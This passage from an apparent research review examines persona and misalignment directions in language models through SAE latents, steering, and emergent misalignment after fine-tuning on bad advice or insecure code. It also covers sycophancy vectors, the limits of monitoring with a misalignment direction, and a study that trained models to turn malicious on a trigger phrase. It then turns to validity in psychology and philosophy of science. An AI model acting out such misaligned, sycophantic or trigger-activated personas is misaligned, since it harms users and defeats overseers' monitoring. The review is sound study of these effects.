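Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the two sets of activations separately and subtracting afterwards. Let *z̄*⁺ and *z̄*⁻ be the average latent activities for responses with and without the trait, and let *ē*⁺ and *ē*⁻ be the average parts of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild. The contrastive direction is then exactly

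v = D(z̄⁺ − z̄⁻) + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where *D* is the matrix of decoder vectors. The SAE now receives only ordinary activations, and the differences in activity can be negative. The first term shows how many latents contribute to the direction and by how much, which the cosine with a single latent cannot show. The second term measures what the dictionary leaves out. If it makes up most of *v*, the low cosines may reflect a poor dictionary more than a disagreement about personas. Model diffing already subtracts in this order.

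### Latents that move the model towards a persona

A latent can also be related to a contrastive direction through its effect on later layers. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, tested this in Gemma 3 4B. They recorded the model as the default Assistant, as four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as a writer of stories. They filtered out latents that were rarely active, did not distinguish these settings or depended on the prompt's wording. They then steered with the rest and had a language model describe the effects. Eleven of these latents normally make text more vivid and literary, and suppressing them made characters sound like the Assistant.

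The team then computed a contrastive direction from the Assistant to the four characters, using 40 neutral prompts. They added and subtracted each latent while the model played a character, and measured how far activations in later layers moved along this direction. Any latent with a positive cosine with this direction would cause some movement just by being added. To allow for this, they steered with 40 random latents, fitted a line that predicts movement from cosine, and subtracted the predicted movement.

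All eleven latents moved the model more than their cosines predicted, towards the characters when added and towards the Assistant when subtracted. At the layer where each had its largest effect, the excess was between 1.0 and 3.7 times the typical variation among random latents. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, since many random latents vary that much and the team reported each latent at its best layer. The evidence is stronger for the latents added at layer 17, whose excess was about 2.8 times the typical variation and persisted through later layers. Latents added at layer 22 had a much weaker effect. The team had chosen the eleven because suppressing them made the text more Assistant-like, so the direction of the movement was expected. The size of the movement is more useful, because it shows that a latent can move the model along a persona direction more strongly than its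 cosine with that direction suggests.

Two of the eleven latents nearly separate the Assistant's responses from the characters'. One was active in 7.7 percent of the Assistant's responses and at least 90 percent of each character's. The other was active in 4.3 percent of the Assistant's responses and nearly all of those by the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 percent of the English teacher's. The teacher's style was the closest of the four to the Assistant's. Danilov and colleagues found a similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was never active for the Assistant and almost always active for the characters. These latents and the Assistant Axis seem to reflect a similar distinction, although *Many Are My Names* uses only four characters and does not use any of the three models that Lu and colleagues used.

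The study also found a reason for the methods to disagree about the Assistant. Many of the Assistant's latents were also active when the model played other characters. One latent, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 percent of responses from the Assistant and from every character. Subtracting the characters' mean from the Assistant's would largely cancel such a latent. A contrastive direction can therefore describe how the Assistant differs from other characters while leaving out much of what makes up the Assistant.

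### Latents and role components

No one appears to have published a figure for how closely SAE latents match the principal components of role vectors. *Many Are My Names* uses a difference between means, and the OpenAI study compares its assistant latent with other directions only through the texts and behaviour associated with that latent.

The other two comparisons do not determine the missing cosine between a latent and a principal component. If a latent is about 80 degrees from a contrastive direction (a cosine of 0.17), and that direction is about 45 degrees from a principal component (a cosine of 0.71), the angle between the latent and the component could be anything from 35 to 125 degrees (cosines from about 0.82 to −0.57). The latent could match the component much better than it matches the contrastive direction, or it could point away from the component.

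Researchers could measure the cosine without training a new SAE, because public SAEs exist for all four of Vetter and colleagues' models. They would only need to record one of these models' activations as it plays Lu and colleagues' roles, then compute the principal components. They should consider strong negative matches as well as positive ones, because a component's sign is arbitrary. They should also expect a modest best match even if both methods work well. A component summarizes differences among hundreds of averaged roles, while an SAE describes each token with only a few dozen latents, so a component such as the one from ghost to consultant could easily combine many latents.

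## Comparing misalignment directions across fine-tuned models

Researchers can also apply one method to several models and compare the resulting directions. This can show whether different kinds of bad training data change a model in the same way, but not whether a direction is independent of the method, because the method is the same each time. So far, models trained on bad advice have given similar directions, while models trained on insecure code have given quite different ones.

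### Models trained on bad advice

The best-known result comes from a 2025 paper by Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model on different sets of bad data and extracted a misalignment direction from each version. Their method gives a contrastive direction, but it uses the fine-tuned model's own misaligned and aligned answers instead of responses to opposed prompts. According to Nadaf, the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*.

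Soligo and colleagues also tested the directions by removing them. If *v* is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation *h* gives

h − (h · v)v

which sets the component along *v* to zero. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment rate from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90 and 78 percent of their misalignment.

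Nadaf notes as a limitation that every model was a low-rank fine-tune of one released checkpoint, so the original weights stayed frozen and training adjusted only a small addition to them. The result therefore applies to small updates to a shared starting point, and does not show whether separately trained models develop the same direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers four model families and uses fitted linear maps to carry directions from one model's activation space to another's. A model's own directions had specific effects on its misalignment, but directions carried over from other models had only non-specific effects.

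The common starting point could also raise the cosines even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents misalignment. Misaligned answers to the same questions contain similar harmful content whichever model writes them, and lightly modified copies of one model should represent similar text similarly. Running the original model on the same answers and computing the direction from its activations would be a useful control.

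Nadaf avoided much of this problem by comparing how fine-tuning shifted the activations, instead of how bad answers differ from good ones. The shifts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. This is good evidence that the three datasets changed the model in much the same way.

The models also seem to share some of the components that produce misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of the same three kinds of advice, then ranked 368 heads by how far each moved activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top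 five were chosen at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001, or about 0.01 if they were chosen only from the six layers that contained all the top heads.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output. Misalignment fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers left the rates at 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 percent. This suggests that the top heads contribute to misalignment, but their overlap across models is not fully independent evidence, because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

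Fine-tuned models can have similar misalignment directions but different characters. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets of bad advice or insecure code, then asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned AI in 96 to 100 percent of runs. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned AI, even though the legal and security models gave harmful answers about as readily as the first three.

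The medical model's direction for harmful answers had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the corresponding directions in the legal and security models. These values fall within the range of 0.65 to 0.81 found among the medical, financial and sports models. In every model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned. If a persona includes a character's view of itself, the directions for harmful answers capture only part of the persona.

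### The insecure-code counterexample

In the medical, financial and sports datasets, a user asks for advice and the Assistant gives it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this shared format might explain the convergence. They used Soligo and colleagues' method to extract misalignment directions from models trained on other kinds of data, including insecure code.

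They also rewrote some datasets as code while keeping the content. For example, in a dataset of unpopular tastes, a user asks the Assistant what music it likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the Assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same answer.

| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
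|---|---|---|---|
| **Olmo 3.1 32B** | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| **Olmo 3.1 32B** | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| **Olmo 3.1 32B** | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
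| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In these comparisons, format affected the direction more than content did. Dangerous medical advice and harmless opinions about music gave nearly the same direction when both were written as conversation, while the same medical advice gave a considerably different direction when it was written as code. Changing the format also reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5 percent on average.

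Sampling error is unlikely to explain the low values. The medical and financial directions have a cosine of 0.77, while the insecure-code and financial directions have a cosine of 0.18. If sampling error alone caused this difference, the formula for the self-agreement ceiling implies that two insecure-code directions from separate samples would have a cosine of only about 0.05. The amount of training is harder to rule out, because Li and colleagues trained their main Olmo models for three passes through the medical data but only one through the insecure code.

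Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.28 percent. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so removing the insecure-code direction barely affected the medical one. The insecure-code direction must contain something that reduced misalignment in the medical model. It might mix misalignment with the difference between code and prose. Li and colleagues don't report removing a random direction as a control, which would have shown how much removing any direction changes the rate.

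A shared data format does not ensure that the directions agree either. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in one setting and harmful in another. For instance, a model trained to recommend that scientists keep their research data also recommended that a mobile app keep its users' private data. The directions for misalignment about privacy, gender equality and physical safety were nearly perpendicular to one another, although all three datasets consisted of questions and answers. These directions came from different sets of questions, so differences in topic probably lowered the cosines. Still, the method evidently does not always produce a high cosine between the directions for two kinds of harmful answer.

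### Fine-tuning compared with a prompted villain

Li and colleagues also object to the idea that a misaligned model has switched to an evil persona. For each test question, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and the average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. The greater this distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this correlation at the best layer from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so it is probably weaker for single questions.

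Models prompted to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. For four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, but −0.08 when the original model had a system prompt telling it to be evil and +0.43 when the prompt included eight examples of evil answers. The correlations varied considerably between models. In Olmo, for example, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil system prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

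The difference does count against a complete switch of persona, which should affect all questions about equally. But a persona could be active only in some contexts. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to be malicious only when a trigger phrase came before the question. The models' evil scores stayed near normal without the trigger, but both the scores and the activations' position along an evil persona vector rose sharply with it. A persona that fine-tuning ties to advice-like questions might similarly fade as questions become less like the training data. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements along the persona vector are correlational, so they do not show that the vector caused the behaviour.

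A second result from Li and colleagues is more troublesome for monitoring a model with a misalignment direction. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change how evil the answer was by more than 50 points out of 100. The activation's position along the misalignment direction correlated strongly with these changes in one model (0.69), but only weakly in another (0.34) and not at all in a third (−0.06).

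### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen 2.5 14B before any fine-tuning on bad data. The model answered a question under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran it on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a contrastive direction. Both runs use the same answer, so the direction cannot reflect differences in answer length, style or content.

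Nadaf used 12 questions each for medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, the differences at 24 layers gave 288 vectors, and Nadaf kept the four perpendicular directions that best accounted for them. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average overlap of 0.513, which was 657 times chance. A shared core of eight dimensions captured 89 percent of the code subspace, so code was not an outlier.

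Some of this overlap probably comes from the prompts, which placed different descriptions of the writer in the same sentence. Nadaf therefore built comparison subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual. These overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, because formality looks much the same in medicine and in code. The overlap between the persona core and the style core is more relevant, and it was 0.182, so 82 percent of the persona core lay outside the style core. That is still more than 100 times chance, so the persona has a real stylistic component, and a different set of style prompts might have captured more of it.

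Nadaf tested whether the subspace matters by removing it from the activations at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad financial advice. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7 to 0.0 percent, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Nadaf also added the leading persona direction at each of the three layers to the original model's activations. Misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the addition and reached 45.4 percent while 98 percent of answers were still coherent. Random directions of the same length produced no misalignment over the same range of strengths.

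The persona subspace also overlaps with the direction of the default Assistant (average cosine 0.565), so removing the subspace could have reduced misalignment by disturbing the Assistant in general. But when Nadaf first made the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant direction, removing it still reduced misalignment to zero.

These are stronger causal tests than most in this field, but they leave several questions open:

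- **The trained behaviour disappeared too.** The share of financial questions that the model answered in the reckless manner it had been trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf scored this behaviour with the same alignment ratings as the broad misalignment, so anything that made every answer aligned would have produced both results. The model may have lost the ability to play any bad character.
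- **The random control was weak.** A random subspace of four dimensions contains less than 0.1 percent of a typical activation's squared length, while the persona subspace contains much more. Removing four other heavily used directions might also have had a large effect.
- **Timing mattered.** Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. Either misalignment has other routes to the output once training has established it, or removal works less well at that stage.
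- **The origin is unknown.** Nadaf studied one model of one size, with low-rank fine-tuning only. That model had already been through post-training, so the subspace could come from either stage of its original training.

### Whether the two results conflict

Li and colleagues conclude that no general misalignment direction exists across all settings, while Nadaf concludes that unrelated bad datasets draw on one persona structure. The measurements behind these conclusions are compatible. Li and colleagues compared single directions that separate a fine-tuned model's bad answers from its good ones, whereas Nadaf compared subspaces that separate two descriptions of a writer in a model without that fine-tuning. Two perpendicular directions can both lie in one four-dimensional subspace, so a cosine of −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions does not rule out a shared persona subspace.

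Nadaf's causal tests also did not cover the disputed case. They used models fine-tuned on bad financial or sports advice. Nadaf did fine-tune the same model on insecure code, but only 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned. The rate was higher, at 4.5 to 8.0 percent, for models trained on the same code with an educational framing, which should have been harmless. The finding that code shares the persona subspace comes from prompts that described a reckless writer of code, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code might not use that subspace.

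The results may also depend on how much of the model fine-tuning can change. Nadaf used low-rank fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues updated all the weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues still found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but it may be important for code. Nadaf describes a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code moved activations along a persona direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In one of their low-rank experiments, removing the persona direction during training lowered misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent and preserved the coding skill, while a random control left misalignment at 4.4 percent.

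If that pattern also holds in Olmo, light training on insecure code would work through the persona subspace, and Li and colleagues' full fine-tuning would have produced misalignment in some other way. Researchers could test this by extracting Nadaf's subspace from the original Olmo model and measuring how much of the insecure-code direction lies inside it after each kind of training. A large share in both cases would support a common persona despite the low cosines. If the share after full fine-tuning were close to what chance would predict, a model could become broadly misaligned without involving the persona subspace.

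## Different directions that produce the same behaviour

Low cosine similarity between persona directions would matter less if the directions steered the model in the same way. But the same steering effect is only weak evidence that two methods found the same thing, because many different directions can produce it.

### Why behaviour cannot single out a direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate their argument with an activation of three numbers and an output of two. The matrix *J*, which converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output, passes on the first two numbers and ignores the third:

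J(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁, x₂)

Take the steering vectors *a* = (2, 1, 4) and *b* = (2, 1, −4). Both change the output by (2, 1), yet their cosine is

(4 + 1 − 16) / 21 ≈ −0.52

The vector (2, 1, 0) also has this effect, at less than half the length. Shortening *a* to the same length would reduce its effect by about half, so a fair comparison of two steering vectors must account for their lengths.

In a real model, *J* differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector's extra component stays hidden from behavioural tests only if *J* ignores it for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that testing more prompts would not help much, because the model's weights determine which directions it ignores. They estimate that Llama 3.1 8B ignores 94 percent of its activation space and Qwen 2.5 3B ignores 86 percent, but they base these estimates on how activations vary, not on *J*. Pushing activations along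 a direction in which they rarely vary can still affect the output.

A direction perpendicular to a steering vector may still affect the model's behaviour. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the components of a steering vector perpendicular to the ideal direction help determine whether steering succeeds.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof also compares only outputs, although they assume a researcher who can read activations. In the example, recorded activations could show whether the third number rises or falls when the trait appears, and therefore whether the contrastive direction looks more like *a* or *b*. The third number would then be a correlate of the trait that later layers don't use. They also list assumptions that would restore a unique answer, for instance that the true vector has few non-zero entries, or that accidental features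 change between settings while the trait stays the same.

Most steering tests reduce each response to a trait score, which captures much less than the full output. Adding a small multiple α of a vector *v* changes this score by approximately α(*g* · *v*), where *g* is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers therefore have about the same effect on the score whenever their dot products with *g* are equal, even if they differ in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to *g*.

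### Testing the equivalence result

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared contrastive directions with first PCs in these Llama and Qwen models and found nearly equal trait scores, despite cosines as low as −0.54. The comparison omits the vectors' lengths and the scores without steering, so it doesn't establish that either vector changed the trait. The negative cosines make this a real concern. A PC's sign is arbitrary, and reversing it would turn −0.54 into +0.54. But if the vectors work, reversing one should also reverse its effect, at least under weak steering. Steering with both signs would be a simple check. If the score is the same either way, the vector probably isn't changing the trait.

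Another version of the paper, in which Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness and humour in the same two models, gives more reason for doubt. They steered with the contrastive direction, with that direction plus a random perpendicular vector, and with the perpendicular vector alone. Adding the perpendicular vector hardly changed the scores, but they had chosen its size so that the sum was about as long as the original direction. Adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so the sum must have pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. If it was at most 5 percent longer, its cosine with the original was at least 0.95, and we should expect similar effects.

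Steering with the perpendicular vector alone is the more informative condition. If the model ignored that vector, steering with it should have had no effect, yet it produced scores 95.6 to 101.5 percent as high as those from the contrastive direction. Most likely, the contrastive direction barely changed the scores either. The formality scores also seem to have been around 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, since Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a difference of 0.022 as less than 2.5 percent, so steering had little room to raise them.

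The scoring was crude as well, relying on marker words, sentence length and similar features of style. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected the scores under equivalent vectors to correlate highly, but the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.41. Noise in the scores also makes differences look smaller when measured in standard deviations, because it increases the standard deviation they are divided by.

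In a test on Qwen that did include unsteered output, the perpendicular component moved the output scores about as much as the extracted direction did. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the component causes large but unsystematic changes that average out. That may be right, but it differs from the explanation in their proof, because it means the model responds to the component and the trait score doesn't capture the response. Their argument that behaviour underdetermines the direction still holds, but their experiments don't show that a contrastive direction and a nearly opposite PC both steer a trait well.

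### Role vectors against a sycophancy vector

The experiment in *Playing Devil's Advocate* is better controlled. The researchers built a contrastive vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 pairs of answers. They compared it with vectors from Lu and colleagues' library, each of which points from the default Assistant to one role. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. They presented each question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93 percent of the time.

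All the vectors had length 1. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each vector on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, although 12 to 15 percent of the test questions had also been used for tuning in another run. In each model, the sycophancy vector and the three main role vectors ended up with the same strength, so a difference in length can't explain the results. The table shows how much steering changed the model's preference for the sycophantic answer (the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities) and, in percentage points, how much it changed how often the model chose that answer.

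| Vector | Gemma: preference | Gemma: choices | Qwen: preference | Qwen: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy vector, subtracted** | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| **Skeptic** | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| **Devil's advocate** | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| **Judge** | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| **Average of ten random vectors** | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors produced 68 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect on preference in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen, although every role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the sycophancy vector. In a small additional test, Qwen still answered all 16 factual claims correctly with the skeptic and judge vectors, so these vectors did not simply make it contradict everything.

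The result is convincing for Gemma, where the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average random vector. In Qwen they were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it. Random vectors there produced an average change equal to 39 percent of the roles' average effect, and 56 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect at that vector's own setting. Much of the apparent equivalence in Qwen could therefore come from a general sensitivity to any added vector. The random vectors were also drawn evenly from the whole space. Random directions within the leading principal components, one of the controls in *SteerCheck*, might have had a larger effect.

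The Assistant Axis shows the same problem. The axis points towards the Assistant, while the role vectors point away from it. In Qwen, steering with a positive multiple of the axis reduced the preference for sycophantic answers by 2.41, more than any vector in the table. If the researchers kept Lu and colleagues' sign for the axis, steering towards the Assistant and steering away from it both reduced sycophancy. A role's name doesn't reliably predict which direction of steering will reduce sycophancy either. The scientist and contrarian vectors reduced it in both models, but this required steering towards the role in Gemma and away from it in Qwen.

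Two vectors can also have similar effects on one measure and different effects on another. In Qwen, the judge vector had 86 percent of the sycophancy vector's effect on preference but only 21 percent of its effect on the answers chosen. Vectors with a high cosine can differ in their effects too. In Gemma, the judge and peacekeeper vectors had a cosine of 0.65, but the judge vector changed the preference by −0.56 and the peacekeeper vector by only −0.05.

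### Why the Assistant Axis and the first PC work alike

Lu and colleagues found that steering along the Assistant Axis and along the first PC had similar effects. The overlap between the two directions is enough to explain this, because their cosine is above 0.71 at the middle layer, where the team steered. If only the component along the axis mattered, steering along the first PC would have at least 71 percent of the effect of equally strong steering along the axis, and making it 1.4 times as strong would make up the difference.

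The equivalence is only approximate, and the differences appeared when Lu and colleagues measured more than one kind of behaviour. Both directions detected the model's drift away from the Assistant in long conversations about therapy and philosophy. However, setting a floor along the first PC reduced harmful replies less than setting one along the axis, and it worked best in somewhat earlier layers. In Gemma's base model, steering with the first PC led the model to describe its purpose in terms of professional work more often, and mental health less often, than steering with the axis did.

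### Three explanations for equal effects

Two vectors that point in different directions might share a small component that produces all of their effect on behaviour. Suppose each has a cosine of *c* with some effective direction *u*, and their remaining components are orthogonal. Their cosine with each other is then *c*². In Qwen, the cosine between a role vector and the reversed sycophancy vector was at most about 0.11, which would fit a cosine of 0.33 between each of them and *u*. If two vectors have a cosine of −0.54 and equal effects at equal lengths, each could have a cosine of at most 0.48 with *u*.

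The shared component can't be the sycophancy vector. In Gemma, the three roles' cosines with that vector were zero or slightly positive, so their components along it should have left sycophancy unchanged or increased it. In Qwen, the components had the right sign to reduce sycophancy but were at most about 11 percent of the push from the sycophancy vector. Any shared component would have to lie along some other direction, and if it were small, it would need a disproportionately large effect.

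The vectors might instead produce the same behaviour by changing different parts of the model's computation. For example, one vector could reduce agreement with the user by making the model play a character who likes to argue, while another could do so by weakening the influence of the user's stated opinion on the answer.

Third, the measure may be too coarse to distinguish the effects. The sycophancy test compares the probabilities of two answers and doesn't record how much probability the model gives to anything else. A vector that makes the model disagree for good reasons and one that makes it choose almost at random can both lower the score.

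Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, examined the model's internals to distinguish explanations of this kind. They obtained vectors for refusal, the tendency to decline requests, by subtracting means, by training a vector to make example responses more likely, and by training one on preferences between paired responses. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they then identified the connections between the model's components that carried its effect. About a tenth of the connections considered were enough to recover 85 percent of the mean-subtraction vector's effect.

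The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by about 90 percent, and a set identified with one vector recovered most of another vector's effect. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect. This is evidence that the vectors do not produce refusal through separate routes. However, the team did not compare these sets with those for a different behaviour, so the shared connections might carry the effect of almost any vector added at that layer.

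Cheng and colleagues also found some support for a small shared component. They could set about 85 percent of a vector's entries to zero in Gemma and 96 percent in Llama while keeping most of its effect, and the remaining entries were in the same positions in different vectors more often than expected by chance. But they chose which entries to keep by how sensitive the model's output was to each one. That sensitivity depends largely on the model, so the positions could match even if the vectors had different values there.

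### Separating the explanations

A useful test would start with vectors that clearly change the behaviour compared with both no steering and matched random vectors, and whose effects reverse when their signs do. Researchers could then compare what the vectors do to the full output instead of a single trait score. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes measuring distances between activations by the difference in the outputs they produce, so that a change with no effect on the output counts as almost no distance. For two steering vectors, the corresponding comparison is

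cos(Jv₁, Jv₂)

with *J* computed separately for each prompt. In the numerical example, *a* and *b* have a cosine of −0.52 in activation space but a cosine of 1 by this measure. If two persona vectors have similar trait scores but a low cosine between their output changes, the trait score is hiding a difference. Tests of other behaviours would then show whether the difference matters.

If the output changes are similar, researchers could test for a shared component. They would first use one set of prompts to estimate *g*, the direction in which the trait score rises fastest. They would then remove the component along *g* from both vectors and steer with the remainders on new prompts. Each remainder would need to be rescaled to at least the length of its original vector, because a shorter vector could have a weaker effect. If a shared component explains the equal effects, the remainders should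 do little, and the removed components alone should work nearly as well as the full vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports a version of this test that removed only the component along the sycophancy vector, but leaves the test out of its main analysis.

Even a component that the two vectors share could feed into more than one route through the later layers. To test for separate routes, researchers could find the parts of the model that carry the first vector's effect, hold them at their unsteered values and steer with each vector in turn. If only the second vector still changes the behaviour, the two use different routes. If neither does, both depend on those parts, but researchers would need to check that a vector for an unrelated trait still works, because they might have blocked a pathway that all steering at that layer requires.

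## When agreement between methods is evidence of reality

Agreement between methods is poor evidence that something is real when the methods share a source of error. Psychologists faced this problem when measuring personality, as did philosophers of science in debates over atoms and cells. They disagree mainly about how, and how much, the methods must differ.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

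Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every psychological test as a combination of a trait and a method. If classmates rate a child's honesty, the score depends on how honest the child is, but also on how classmates rate people. They might give a popular child high marks for everything. Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and correlate all the scores. They look for four things:

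1. Different methods give clearly correlated scores for the same trait.
2. This correlation is higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

Campbell and Fiske call the agreement in condition 1 convergent validity and the separation in conditions 2 to 4 discriminant validity. They found that tests rarely met all four conditions. In data from 1934 on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. But each trait's rating correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with the score for the same trait on a word-association test. The ratings apparently reflected the classmates' general opinion of a child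 more than any of the four traits.

A test of "social intelligence" used three methods, with subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These subtests had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness that used a different format. The modest agreement between the three methods therefore gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate trait. The same doubt applies to a cosine between two "evil" directions until researchers compare it with the cosines between evil directions and directions for other traits.

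The comparison remains useful even when the methods are not fully independent. A shared source of error raises all the correlations between two methods, including those between different traits. If the correlations for the same trait are still clearly higher, the excess is evidence for the trait. Campbell and Fiske think this relative kind of validity is perhaps all that researchers can hope for.

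Researchers can never fully establish discriminant validity, because they can only show that a trait differs from the other traits they measured. The line between trait and method also depends on the researcher's purpose. A habit of choosing extreme answers is a nuisance when measuring honesty but the trait of interest when studying response habits. Wimsatt later wondered whether this difficulty in separating the phenomenon from the tools had especially affected the personality studies, and Fiske agreed.

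### Robustness and the argument from coincidence

Wimsatt extended this reasoning from psychological traits to anything that scientists detect, measure or derive. To establish robustness, researchers have to show that independent methods agree, find the range of conditions over which the agreement holds, and explain any failures.

Part of Wimsatt's case is a calculation about reliability. If each step in an argument fails independently with probability *p*, a chain of *m* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. If the conclusion instead has *m* separate one-step derivations, the probability that they all fail is only *p*ᵐ, so each extra derivation makes the conclusion more reliable. But the second formula is correct only if the failure of one derivation does not make the failure of another more likely.

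The best-known example comes from microscopy. Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) describes small dots that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. Biologists suspected that the microscope might be producing the dots, so they mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed the same squares with the electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots had the same arrangement in both sets of pictures. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but changed his mind after examining the pictures. The electron microscope passes electrons through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope records light that the specimen re-emits, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

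Stated in premises, the argument from coincidence runs as follows:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. The methods share no source of error that would produce this result.
3. Methods with unrelated errors would be very unlikely to give the same result by accident.
4. If the result reflected a real feature, the methods would be fairly likely to give it.
5. Therefore, the result probably reflects a real feature and is not an artifact.

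Whether the third premise holds depends on how detailed the result is. Two faulty instruments could easily agree by accident that a cell contains dots, but they are unlikely to agree by accident on the positions of a dozen dots. Most of the disputes are about the second premise, because researchers can share an error without knowing it.

Hacking draws a limited conclusion from the argument. The argument does not show what dense bodies are or do, which is a matter for biochemistry, and Hacking accepts that it can be wrong. Microscopists have other grounds for trusting their instruments. Manufacturers make the lettered grids by drawing a large grid in ink, shrinking it photographically and depositing metal on the result. Microscopes of a dozen kinds then show the letters that were drawn. People know the letters before they look, so they can check an instrument directly instead of relying on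 its agreement with another.

### Perrin and Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (about two grams for hydrogen). In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected thirteen ways to determine it. Several used Brownian motion, the irregular movement of tiny grains suspended in a liquid.

One method relies on the fact that suspended grains become sparser with height, as air does. Let *n*₀ be the concentration of grains at one level and *n* the concentration at a height *h* above it. Then

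N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (mgh)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *m* the mass of a grain minus the mass of the liquid it displaces. Another method uses Albert Einstein's theory of how far a grain wanders. If grains of radius *r* in a liquid of viscosity η have a mean squared displacement *s*² along one axis in time *t*, then

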